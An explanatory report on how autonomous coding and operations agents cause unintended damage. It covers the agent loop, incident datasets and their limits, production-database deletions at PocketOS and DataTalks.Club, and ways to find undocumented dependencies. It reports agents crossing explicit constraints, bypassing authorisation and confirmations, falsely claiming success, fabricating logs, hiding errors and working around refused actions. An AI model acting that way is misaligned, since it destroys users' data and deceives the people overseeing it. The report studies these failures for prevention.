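# How autonomous AI agents fail inside existing software systems

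## Agents, existing systems and what counts as a failure

An autonomous AI agent is a program in which a language model (software that generates text) chooses actions and carries them out with tools, step by step, to reach a goal that a person has set. Companies use agents to edit code, run commands and manage servers. Most of this work happens in existing software systems that were built for people to operate, and agents sometimes damage those systems during routine jobs. The damage ranges from an oversized cloud bill to the loss of a company's live data. The causes lie partly in the agent and partly in the system.

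### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The agent is the program around the model. It offers the model a set of tools, such as one to read files and one to run commands, and carries out the calls that the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of each tool, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

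The pattern goes back at least to *ReAct* (2022), which had a language model alternate between written reasoning and actions that affect things outside the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which programmers set the order of model and tool calls in advance. In an agent, the model determines the order as it works, so nobody can know beforehand which commands will run.

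A small task illustrates the loop. A web shop charges 5.90 euros for delivery and will charge 4.90 from the first of next month. The staff ask an agent to set the new charge first on the staging server, a copy of the shop where they test changes. The model requests a search of the server's files for the word "delivery", and the program returns four file names. The model requests the contents of the most likely file, a settings file, and finds a line with the old charge. It requests an edit to that line, then a restart of the shop software so that the new charge takes effect, then a test order. The checkout page shows 4.90. The model makes no further requests and reports that the delivery charge on staging is now 4.90.

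That makes five tool calls and one message. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes a similar job, fixing three failing tests, in four passes. The agent runs the tests in the first pass, reads two files in the second, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth. Longer jobs chain dozens of calls in the same way. Unless the user caps the number of passes or the spending, the loop runs until the model stops requesting tools.

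The user reads the closing message, but Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or changed on the machine. The message may not match that code. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer's report of an agent that claimed to have restored a configuration file while its own changes were still in it.

### The systems in which agents work

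Production is the live system that users depend on. Staging is a copy where staff try out changes. Deployment moves a change into production, and at many firms a script does this as soon as the tests pass. Programmers can recover code fairly easily after a bad change because they keep earlier versions. The web shop's orders and customer records are harder to recover because they exist only in a database and its backups. A database is a program that stores records and lets other programs read, change or delete them. Backups are copies that staff can load if the original is lost, so they help only if the same accident cannot destroy them too.

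A person or program gets into a database or server by presenting a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act with certain permissions. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists the tokens that the hosting company Railway issues, which range from those that open everything in a customer's account to those that open a single environment, such as staging, within one project. A token works for whoever holds it. Railway's interface for programs checked that the token was valid and then ran the operation, treating an agent exactly like the deployment scripts the company had built the interface for.

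Agents commonly have the same access as the person who starts them. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command that the user could run from the command line. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit, but it saves no such copy for actions on databases, remote services or deployments. In the web shop, the built-in undo therefore covers the settings file but not the orders.

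Engineers now often define servers and databases in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. The files describe the machines a company should have, and a tool creates, changes or deletes machines until they match the files. According to HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?*, this widely used tool compares the files with its own record of what exists, the state file, and prints a plan of everything it will create, update or destroy. It carries out the plan once someone approves it. The files describe an end state rather than steps, so an engineer who deletes the paragraph about a database has, in effect, ordered the deletion of the database. An out-of-date state file leads to a wrong plan. HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform* notes that commands act on the currently selected workspace. If a firm keeps staging in one workspace and production in another, a command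 meant to remove staging removes the live system when someone runs it in the production workspace.

### What counts as a failure

In this report, a failure is unintended harm that an agent does during a well-meant task. The idea predates today's agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the word "accident" for cases where a designer has a certain task in mind and the system that carries it out produces harmful and unexpected results. One example is a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. The robot's objective covers only the box, and an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest.

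Amodei and colleagues had numerical reward functions in mind, but a request in plain words has the same gap. "Set the delivery charge on staging to 4.90" leaves out everything else on the server. A language model fills much of the gap from general knowledge. It has learned from its training text, for example, that shopkeepers want to keep their orders, but not what is peculiar to this one shop.

Al Hasan and Biswas use the term "operational safety" for coding agents, and it covers unintended harm during benign, goal-directed use. In one of the 547 such incidents they collected, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent picked a database that cost $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the price tiers. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost around $30. This was a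 failure even though nothing crashed and nobody lost data.

Some classifications depend on what the AI system knew. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses "mistake" only for harm that the system did not know it would cause, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line in need of maintenance and burns it out. It uses "misalignment" for harm that the system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. The distinction is useful to people who train models but hard to apply from outside. When an agent changes a configuration file after a developer has told it only to add new code, as happened in another of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, the record of commands is not enough to establish what the model "knew". The developer's aim and the resulting damage are much easier to establish, and they are enough to call the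 event a failure.

An attack falls outside the definition because somebody intends the harm. For example, a stranger might hide instructions to the agent in a product review on the web shop. If the agent follows them, the damage may look the same as in an accident, but an attacker whose first attempt fails will try again with different wording. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, and the separate defences it requires.

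A wrong answer that nobody acts on is also outside this report's scope. Suppose the shop's staff ask a chatbot where the delivery charge is stored and it names the wrong file. An employee opens the file, doesn't find the charge and loses a minute. Syed and colleagues observe that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent with access to an account or a server may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. Al Hasan and Biswas see this shift from suggestion to execution as the main source of the risks they study.

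Some problems are ordinary bugs in the agent's own program. Bolin describes one in Codex, where the program listed its tools to the model in an inconsistent order. This prevented it from reusing earlier computation and made the agent less efficient, but it did not harm the user's system. Al Hasan and Biswas dropped six projects from their study because reports of this sort, about interface bugs and local set-up errors, filled the projects' issue lists. However, they did count a case in which a defect in an agent's file-writing tool garbled characters in a user's files, which was reasonable because it damaged the user's data.

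### Three conditions that spoil the same task

In the delivery charge example, suppose a former employee once wrote a script that reads the staging server's settings file every night and sends the charge to a price-comparison site. This is an undocumented dependency, meaning that one part of a system relies on another and this isn't recorded anywhere the agent or a newcomer would look. The agent correctly changes the charge in the staging server's settings file to 4.90. By morning the comparison site advertises delivery at 4.90, while the live shop still charges 5.90. The script runs on a different machine, so the agent would not have found it even by carefully reading everything on the staging server.

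Or suppose the charge is stored in a database, and whoever set up staging copied the whole production server, including its passwords. Staging then connects to the production database. A component boundary defines what belongs to a part of a system, who owns that part and what may cross the boundary. The staff assume that such a boundary separates staging from production, but no one has built it. The agent changes one record, and the live shop starts undercharging every customer by a euro. The agent's test order also goes to the warehouse as a real one.

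The third condition is weak validation. Validation here means any check, before or after an action, that the action is the intended one and had the intended effect. This time the servers are separate and there is no forgotten script, but the agent puts the new charge in a line that applies to all countries, including those where shipping a parcel costs the shop 14 euros. The test order has a domestic address and shows a charge of 4.90 euros. The automatic tests pass because nobody wrote one for a foreign address. After the next deployment to production, the shop loses about nine euros on every parcel sent abroad, and customers rarely report being undercharged.

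In all three versions the agent ends with the same true message, that the delivery charge on staging is 4.90. Better validation would have helped more with the shared database than with the comparison site. A look at the live shop's checkout page would have revealed the shared database within seconds, but it would not have revealed the link to the comparison site, because a person or program has to suspect a link before testing it.

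Real cases mix the conditions. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane describes what happened at PocketOS, his small firm that makes software for car-rental companies. An agent working on a staging task used a token from an unrelated file to delete the production database, and no step required confirmation. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered it.

### What human-paced operation supplied

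Forgotten scripts and shared passwords are common in old systems, many of which ran tolerably for years. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against AI systems' mistakes as against human ones when there is no adversary. They are concerned with harm to humanity at large, which is far more serious than a web shop's losses. Their expectation is plausible for safeguards that engineers have built into a system. A test for foreign addresses, for example, catches the wrong delivery charge whether a person or an agent typed it. But existing systems were also partly protected by human-paced operation, which nobody built into them. A person issued each change, and there was time between changes to look and object.

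An employee who opens the database to change the delivery charge may notice new orders arriving every few seconds, which is odd for a staging server, and stop. Abdelwahab writes that a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. Software can build in a pause, as Claude Code does in its manual mode by asking before every file edit and shell command. In recent versions, though, terminal sessions start by default in a mode where a classifier, a separate automatic check, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. If the classifier has no information about the shared database, it has no reason to block a one-line change to a delivery charge, which looks harmless.

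The same employee may remember that the comparison site showed wrong prices last spring after somebody changed that file. An agent's memory of such things depends on what someone has written down. Anthropic says that each new Claude Code session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones. The program does load notes that the user or the agent has saved. During a long session, it condenses older material to save space and can lose early instructions.

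People also ask each other. A colleague can answer "Does anything else use this file?" in ten seconds, and may be the only person who knows about the dependency. Agents can ask their users questions too, and Claude Code has a tool for it, but the model has to generate the question, and the person who started the job may be away or may never have heard of the script. Abdelwahab writes that after an error a person stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes matters worse. He gives no figures, and he writes for the company whose interface carried out the PocketOS deletion, so this is the impression of an interested party. It has some support in Anthropic's documentation, according to which Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed when a permission rule refuses a tool call. Trying a different approach is sensible when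 a software package is missing, but dangerous when the refusal was meant to stop the agent from doing what it was attempting.

When employees do this work, the delays between steps give them unplanned chances to notice mistakes. Between the edit and the restart, an employee might answer the phone, reread the request, or hear from the warehouse that a strange order has come in. Syed and colleagues include the loss of these delays in their definition of an agentic system, in which human oversight happens much less often than the system acts. In the delivery task, the agent makes five tool calls with no natural pause in which the warehouse could phone before the agent finishes.

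## Estimating the risk from recorded incidents

A firm deciding whether to let an agent work on its servers needs to know how often agents cause damage and how serious it is. Public records are fairly informative about what kinds of damage occur and how severe they are, but they are a poor guide to frequency because researchers have collected hundreds of incidents and hardly anyone has counted the jobs that went well.

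### How researchers collect incidents

Al Hasan and Biswas drew their 547 incidents from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and users can file public problem reports, known as issues. They gathered 16,586 issues from 13 projects, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on each issue, which cut the number to 789. Human reviewers then discarded set-up errors, feature requests phrased as safety concerns and bugs without operational consequences, leaving 547. These make up 3.3% of the issues gathered, which is different from the share of agents' jobs that went wrong.

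The reviewers gave each incident one or more labels. Al Hasan first read 118 issues to draft the categories. Two other annotators practised on 100 issues and then labelled two more batches on their own. Their agreement with his labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93 on one batch and 1.00 on the other, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators therefore read the reports in much the same way, but the reports may still be wrong, since each is one user's account and many leave out the exact request the user typed.

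For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, academic demonstrations and the press. They found 602 candidates, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses 695 incidents from two public databases that rely on media reports. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases without an attacker, but Cyera sells data-security products, so its report is useful at most for finding cases to look up. These totals depend on where the collectors searched and what they accepted as an incident, so none of them is an estimate of how many incidents have happened.

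### Types, severity and causes

Al Hasan and Biswas sorted the failures into 33 types, some of which appear only in the research papers they also reviewed. The table lists the six most common types in the GitHub reports. One incident can belong to several types.

| Type | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Acted against an explicit instruction | 221 |
| Destructive operation | Deleted data, code or system files without authorisation | 134 |
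| Authorisation bypass | Got around an access limit or a required confirmation | 100 |
| Contextual forgetting | Lost track of something settled earlier in the work | 89 |
| Deception | Claimed, without evidence, to have done something | 86 |
| Fabrication | Produced false evidence, such as a made-up log | 53 |

"Deception" here describes the text that the agent produced and implies nothing about intent.

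The reviewers also scored severity from 1 to 5. They gave 176 incidents a 4 ("high"), for severe damage that takes extensive manual work to repair, and 150 a 5 ("critical"), for immediate and irreversible harm. Nearly 60% of the incidents (326 of 547) therefore scored 4 or 5. The critical incidents vary widely, and include both the $2,400 cloud bill described earlier, which a company would barely notice, and an eight-hour session in which an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code. Part of a system stopped working properly in 411 incidents, somebody lost data in 170, there was a security breach in 101, and somebody lost money in 48.

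At least one of the incidents was a near miss. An agent relied on notes that were eight days old, wrongly concluded that a website's login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild the system. Al Hasan and Biswas count this as a loss of functionality, although they describe only a plan. The case is worth recording, but including it makes the total of 547 slightly larger than the number of times an agent did harm.

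Over 65% of the incidents arose while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Writing documentation accounted for 46 incidents and optimisation for 18. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that permission to change things makes a breakdown more likely. That is plausible, but the counts don't establish it, because developers may ask agents to fix bugs far more often than to write documentation. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that their data do not give a probability of failure for any task.

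The comparison of severity is more reliable because it does not depend on how often people assign each task. Severity was high or critical in 65.1% of bug-fixing failures and 68.4% of setup and configuration failures, but in less than half of documentation and optimisation failures. These percentages could still mislead if users overlook small bug-fixing failures but report small documentation failures.

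The most common contributing factor, in 244 incidents, was that the agent put its main task ahead of a restriction. In 141 incidents, it treated something sensitive like any other file. One agent, asked to find out why a request was failing for lack of authorisation, searched the developer's computer for credentials, took some from a settings file and sent them in a request, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. Other frequent factors were false beliefs about the system (136), setting up tools without checking the environment (134) and shortcuts that removed an error message without fixing the fault (122).

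These causes are less certain than the types. Public issues rarely include a full record of what the agent did, so the annotators had to infer why it did it. Some of the evidence is the agent's own explanation, such as a statement that it had been "taking shortcuts", but a language model can generate a convincing explanation whether or not it is accurate. Al Hasan and Biswas traced 9 of 15 sampled incidents to the model and 6 to the program around it. The sample is very small, but it is a reason to doubt that a firm can remove the risk just by buying a better model.

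### Harm that happened and harm that was possible

Many published "agent incidents" are demonstrations in which nobody suffered a loss. Kumar and colleagues therefore separate realised harm, which had consequences for a real person or organisation, from demonstrated capability. They count the reported deletion of a live database by an agent on Replit, a coding platform, as realised harm. Researchers also showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but Kumar and colleagues count this as demonstrated capability because they found no documented harm to a customer.

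Of the registry's 487 records, 184 involve realised harm. Among the 336 in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 do, or 24%. That percentage depends heavily on how many demonstrations security researchers publish, and leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises it to 40%. It is therefore not an estimate of the probability that an agent's error does damage.

Kumar and colleagues classify 92 records as safety failures, meaning that no attacker triggered the event. These are the relevant records for estimating harm during ordinary tasks, and harm occurred in 87 of them. But many involve physical machines that run without generative AI. Adding up the registry's breakdown gives 38 safety failures in which a generative system acted. Harm occurred in 34 of these, but 38 records is a small sample for someone choosing a coding agent.

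Autonomy may well increase the danger, but the registry doesn't show that it does. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants, which act only when a user prompts them, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. However, most records about assistants are researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports, which almost never involve harm. Only 7 of the 83 assistant records come from accidents or from attacks outside the laboratory, compared with 33 of 59 for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave every level of autonomy the same mix of sources, using the whole registry, the share of records with realised harm ranged only from 34% to 45% and didn't rise steadily with autonomy.

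The records also give a buyer limited evidence about which safeguards work. The sources don't describe how any safeguard performed in 390 of the 487 records, and they don't establish how much access the agent's tools had in any of them. People also seldom publish reports about safeguards that worked. The authors disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could influence what they looked for, but they make no claim about how likely an incident is.

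### A rate per session

Estimating how often agents fail requires records that include uneventful work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, from 1,639 projects. The developers had published the logs or agreed to have them published. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. A second pass removed nearly half of these episodes because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine.

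In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only time or trust in the agent. In another 1,361 episodes, about one for every 15 sessions, the agent damaged a system in a way that was easy to reverse. In eleven, about one for every 1,900 sessions, the damage was hard to reverse. In one of these, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent changed the Terraform files for the service that held the user accounts, which caused Terraform to replace the whole collection of accounts. The developer reported the loss of existing user data. A later Terraform plan would have deleted the collection again.

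The estimate of one in 1,900 is useful but uncertain. The model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64 of 100 sampled episodes, and with a total of only eleven, a few wrong labels could change the estimate substantially. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with a different model, they reported only that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes, a limit almost thirty times the 0.07% in the main analysis.

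The method also misses any failure that the developer did not object to in the conversation. It would miss the oversized database, because the developer complained six months later, and it would miss cases where someone repaired the agent's work by hand without saying so in the conversation. The logs come from developers willing to share them and underrepresent private projects and work inside companies, where an agent is more likely to have access to a live customer database.

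The developers were also watching the agents work. In the 1,504 episodes where the log shows how the problem ended, the agent corrected itself without prompting in 3% and after an objection in 91%. This contrast is partly due to the method, which counts an episode only if the developer objected. Even so, the sessions are evidence only about supervised agents, and more mistakes are likely to reach the system when a firm leaves an agent to work unattended overnight.

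Agents working from the command line caused a larger share of their damage outside the project than agents working in a code editor. Of the episodes that damaged something, 7.8% on the command line affected outside systems, compared with 1.6% in editors. Agents can more easily deploy software and call outside services from the command line, but the tools and tasks also differed, so the command line may not be the cause.

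Episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but ignored constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Al Hasan and Biswas's issues run only to January 2026, so neither study covers the models that a firm would deploy late in 2026.

### Why a count is not a rate

A single session can contain many actions. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of 6,000 command-line sessions that contained more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 60 per session. A session might contain 60 harmless file reads or a single command that empties a database. Calculating a rate per action would require a count of the dangerous commands that agents ran, including those that caused no trouble, and the public collections don't include that count.

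Incident databases also miss an unknown number of failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an event and a public database. In the case of the web shop that loses nine euros on every parcel sent abroad, someone has to detect the loss, attribute it to the agent, record it and report it. A database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If each filter let through half of the failures that reached it, 1 in 64 would enter the database. The PocketOS deletion became public because Crane wrote about it, but the shop's owner has little reason to write about undercharged parcels.

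The filters favour sudden, dramatic and clearly AI-related harm to people who speak English and complain loudly. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and the media, receives more reports when AI attracts more attention and may receive fewer as AI becomes routine. The monthly number of labels in Al Hasan and Biswas's data rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, but a jump in the number of users could have caused that rise without any change in the agents.

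Agents sometimes fail to report the damage they cause. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports experiments in which at least one in five damaging trials ended without a usable account of the damage, mostly because the agent ran out of turns.

Suppose the public record for one year contains ten cases in which an agent deleted a live database. All the numbers in this table are invented, and both columns fit the record equally well.

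| | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions on the public record | 10 | 10 |
| Share of deletions that become public | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Actual deletions | 20 | 1,000 |
| Database commands that agents ran | 100 million | 1 million |
| Deletions per command | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1,000 |

A firm whose agent runs 10,000 such commands a year should expect one deletion every 500 years at the low rate and ten a year at the high rate. Ten more reports would not help the firm determine which rate applies to it.

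The comparison with human staff is just as uncertain. If employees delete a live database once in every 50,000 commands, the agent is a hundred times safer than they are by the figures in one column and fifty times more dangerous by those in the other. The incident collections contain no matching figure for people, because human mistakes aren't reported as issues against coding agents.

Experiments avoid part of the problem because the experimenters count every run. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes tests that recreate 96 reported incidents. In sessions that recreated the loss of production data, current models wiped the live records about half the time, while the records survived in all 15 control sessions. This is strong evidence that the hazard is real and still affects newer models. But the experimenters introduced the hazard deliberately, so estimating a particular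 firm's risk also requires knowing how often its agents will encounter such a hazard.

The firm is best placed to find out. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends audit data from organisations that run AI systems as the most direct source of denominators, together with logs of near misses, meaning errors caught before they took effect. A clean record is also informative if it is long enough. After 3,000 database commands without a deletion, a firm can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided that the commands are independent and later ones resemble them. That would rule out rates well above the one in the right-hand column. The firm would need about 15 million clean commands to be equally confident that the rate is no higher than the one in the left-hand column.

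### How the records relate to the three conditions

The delivery-charge example had three versions, with an undocumented dependency, a missing component boundary and weak validation. The recorded types match these conditions unevenly.

Many of the 100 authorisation bypasses and some of the 44 leaks of secrets involved a missing boundary, where the agent could reach something that the user assumed was out of bounds. In one bypass, an agent left its assigned folder and changed source files in a separate project. The replicated incidents show a similar pattern. Of the 72 with real-world harm, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* classifies 62 as having no attacker. In these, an agent doing its assigned task missed an ordinary hazard, such as a database shared between staging and production.

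Weak validation appears wherever a user accepted the agent's word. Besides deception and fabrication, Al Hasan and Biswas used the label "false assurance" 50 times, for flawed or untested work that an agent presented with confidence. In another 13 incidents, the agent disabled a check or hid an error so that a problem no longer appeared. The 134 destructive operations are harder to classify because the label covers both those caused by excessive access and those caused by a missing check.

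Constraint violations, the most common type, fit none of the conditions. In all 221, the user had stated the limit and the agent crossed it, so better documentation would not have helped. Software could enforce some of these limits. For example, a rule against changing existing code can be enforced by restricting which files the agent may write to. An instruction to keep the existing design is much harder to enforce with software. Tang and colleagues also found that constraint violations were the most common type, occurring in 38% of episodes, close to the 40% in the GitHub reports. The similar figures are limited evidence of how common these violations are, because both studies depend on users' complaints, and users who have given an explicit instruction are well placed to notice a breach. In the 89 incidents of contextual forgetting, the agent had also already received the relevant information.

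Undocumented dependencies have no separate category. The closest is damage to the working environment, with 24 incidents. In one, an agent reorganised files during a service migration and broke links across the workspace. Users typically report what broke, but not whether the dependency was documented. Some, like the web shop's staff with the price-comparison site, may never learn that the dependency existed.

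## Finding dependencies that nobody wrote down

Incident reports provide weaker evidence about hidden dependencies than the work of engineers who searched for them, usually because they wanted to change or switch off an old system. Much of that work predates coding agents, but agents now face the same problem.

### Kinds of undocumented dependency

Two parts of a system may share a resource, such as a database or a network, even though neither part's documentation mentions the other. In the web shop, staging and production shared a database because somebody had copied a password. Sharing often saves money, but it becomes dangerous when someone changes or deletes the shared resource with only one of its users in mind.

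Software also relies on assumptions about its environment, for example that a settings file exists or that a server name points to the test copy. *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, a post by the database tool maker Prisma, mentions a case in which a request to add one field to a database ended with 87 tables deleted, because a settings file pointed to production.

According to Hyrum's law, once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whether or not the documentation promises it. Suppose the web shop's order list happens to show the newest orders first, and the accountant's spreadsheet copies the top 50 rows every evening. If an agent removes the sorting to make the list load faster, the spreadsheet fills with old orders. In a chapter on retiring old software, Google uses the law to explain why a system with more users is harder to switch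 off, because more of them use it in ways that merely happen to work.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes one version of this problem as "undeclared consumers". One team writes a machine-learning model's predictions to a file or log, and other teams' programs start reading them. Without access controls, the first team may never learn of these programs, and even an improvement to its model can harm them. The paper attributes this to engineers with a deadline using whatever data is at hand. It also gives a hypothetical example in which a company introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones alongside them. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and a model that still uses them for some products goes wrong.

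Some parts of a system work only if things happen in a certain order or at certain times. Suppose a web shop closes its daily accounts at 1:30 a.m. and imports the totals into its stock system at 2:00. If an agent moves the first job to 2:30 to spread the load on the server, both jobs still finish without an error, but the stock system is left a day behind.

Some knowledge exists only in people's heads. *Rasoi* (2026), a study of diagrams for reviewing agents' changes, observes that in many software teams a few people know how the major parts connect and how the system came to be built that way. This knowledge can concern the business as well as the software. If a shop owner has phoned a large customer and promised free delivery, no file contains the promise, and an agent that tidies up the delivery rules may break it.

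### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and related subjects. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes how Claude Code deleted the live systems behind his course platform in February 2026, including a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

He was moving a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Terraform already managed the course platform there, and he decided to add the new site to the same Terraform setup and private network. The agent advised keeping the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

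At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, Grigorev started deploying the new site from a new laptop, with the agent running Terraform. Terraform's state file, which records the infrastructure that already exists, was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the whole setup as missing and began to create everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, asked the agent why, and cancelled the run, but by then AWS had created some duplicates.

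Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder from his old computer, moved the archive to his new laptop and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the duplicates with the originals. He didn't notice that when the agent unpacked the archive, the old state file replaced the current one, so Terraform's record now described the live course platform.

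The agent then reported that it could not finish the job with the AWS tool and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. It said this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev thought the state file listed only duplicates, so he let the command run. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the course platform's database, servers and network, along with the database's automatic backups.

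Around midnight he upgraded his AWS support contract, which added about 10% to his bill. Support staff found a copy of the database that he could not see in his own account, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of its tables held 1,943,200 rows.

Later accounts differ on the order of events. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview published by a maker of incident-management software, Grigorev says that the agent finished deleting before he brought the archive over. Later in the interview he says his mistake was mentioning the archive before checking that the cleanup was done, which fits his original post better. He also recalls that the agent proposed `terraform destroy` because deleting resources one by one was boring, whereas the post says it could not complete the deletion. The interview adds that he had switched off permission requests, that the first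 plan contained about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected, and that he had told the agent not to touch production.

The missing state file by itself produced only duplicates. The deletion also required the old state file to be in the working folder before anyone ran `terraform destroy`, so Fortune (2026) oversimplifies when it attributes the root cause to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* confirms that the agent advised against sharing, a detail that some retellings of an "AI deletes database" story could easily omit.

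Three kinds of dependency contributed to the failure. Grigorev and the agent both knew about the shared setup. Neither knew that the state file existed only on the old laptop, because Grigorev had assumed it was in online storage. The cleanup also had to finish before the real state file came back, but neither of them stated this requirement. Grigorev teaches Terraform, so he knew the general rule behind it, but he didn't know that the agent had swapped the file.

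### Ways of finding them

The quickest method is to search the company's code for the name of the file, table or function about to change, which an agent can do in seconds. More elaborate tools analyse code without running it and build a graph of which parts use which. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes SCARF, which uses such a graph to delete unused code. In five years it deleted more than 100 million lines. The graph misses references that a program constructs while it runs, for example when it looks up the code for a web page in a table of addresses. Meta therefore also searches for the names as plain text, though this sometimes keeps code that nobody needs. Even so, SCARF has proposed wrong deletions, and some have reached production.

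Code search is less effective at finding dependencies on data. Sculley and colleagues note that standard programming tools can trace dependencies between pieces of code, while comparable tools for data are far less common. In the web shop, a code search would miss the price-comparison script if the former employee never put it in the company's code collection.

Runtime traces record what a program does while it runs, including which functions it calls and which files it opens, so they catch references that a code search misses. Someone has to set up the recording, which can slow the program down, and the trace covers only the recorded period. Traces from June will not contain the annual stock report. A trace of the shop's software would not contain the price-comparison script either, because the script reads the settings file directly.

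Access logs record who or what used a resource, including programs that nobody remembered. The staging server's log might contain a nightly login from an unfamiliar machine, which would lead the staff to the script. Meta uses such logs to check whether a web address still receives requests before SCARF removes the code behind it. The developers of Open edX, an online-learning platform, monitor old code before deleting it. According to Open edX's *Monitoring and observability around deprecating old code*, this monitoring once revealed that somebody had added a new use on the same day that the last known uses disappeared. The guide also warns that its usual monitoring records only a sample of events, so it can miss rare uses. Logs are little help if several programs share one password, since they then appear as the same user. The company must also have started keeping the logs before it needs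 them.

Infrastructure records include Terraform's state file, the cloud provider's list of servers and the schedules of automatic jobs. They are quick to read, and comparing them can reveal servers that somebody created by hand. But a list of servers doesn't show which ones depend on each other or why. A record can also be missing or describe a different system from the one the reader has in mind, as the DataTalks.Club case shows.

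Asking the owners takes other people's time, but it may be the only way to learn about the promise of free delivery. Asking fails when the owner has left or there never was one. Google reports that every organisation of reasonable size has projects that people still use but nobody clearly owns, and that some teams do not know they depend on an obsolete system.

The last method is to disconnect something for a while and see what breaks. Before switching off a system for good, Google's teams often announce planned outages that grow longer over weeks or months. Google's engineers also occasionally rename internal parts of a program to find out who was using them without realising it. Disconnecting a system can reveal unrecorded dependencies, but it interrupts people's work, and somebody must be ready to reconnect it quickly. It also misses jobs that don't run during the outage and failures that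 nobody notices. If the shop's staff removed the settings file for one night, the comparison site might keep showing yesterday's price. Because an unannounced outage is itself a failure, an agent shouldn't try this on a production system on its own initiative.

### What agents miss and where they search more thoroughly

An engineer who remembers past trouble with a file knows to look for whatever depends on it. *PRAXIS* (2026) studied agents that lacked a team's unwritten rules. In one case, the missing rule was in neither the request nor the code the agent could read. The agent showed no sign of doubt and submitted well-formed code that failed every test. Nothing it had read suggested that a rule was missing, so it had no reason to look further or ask.

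Agents also overlook rules that are partly visible in the code. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that rebuilt parts of an old system. The agent carried over the rules that the old code stated directly but missed others hidden in optional parameters and settings. One missed rule prevented users from deleting certain codes, some of which came from a value that the program loaded from its database at startup. An agent reading only the program's files could tell that the value mattered but not what it was. The study recommends telling the agent about important restrictions instead of expecting it to infer them.

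DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, studied a wider range of errors by building more than 15 applications with five coding tools and sorting hundreds of failures into nine patterns. The tests reflect the tools as of November 2025.

| Pattern | An example from the study |
|---|---|
| Mismatch between request and display | A calendar appears as a single column instead of a grid |
| Faulty handling of the current state | A task dragged to a new place in a list ends up in the wrong order |
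| Wrong business rule | A discount for orders over $40 applies only to single items over $40 |
| Data errors | An update uses a record's identifier from the wrong system |
| Failed connections to other services | The agent uses a made-up key instead of asking for the real one |
| Security gaps | Ordinary users receive information from private code |
| Repeated code | Two functions each contain their own copy of the same connection set-up |
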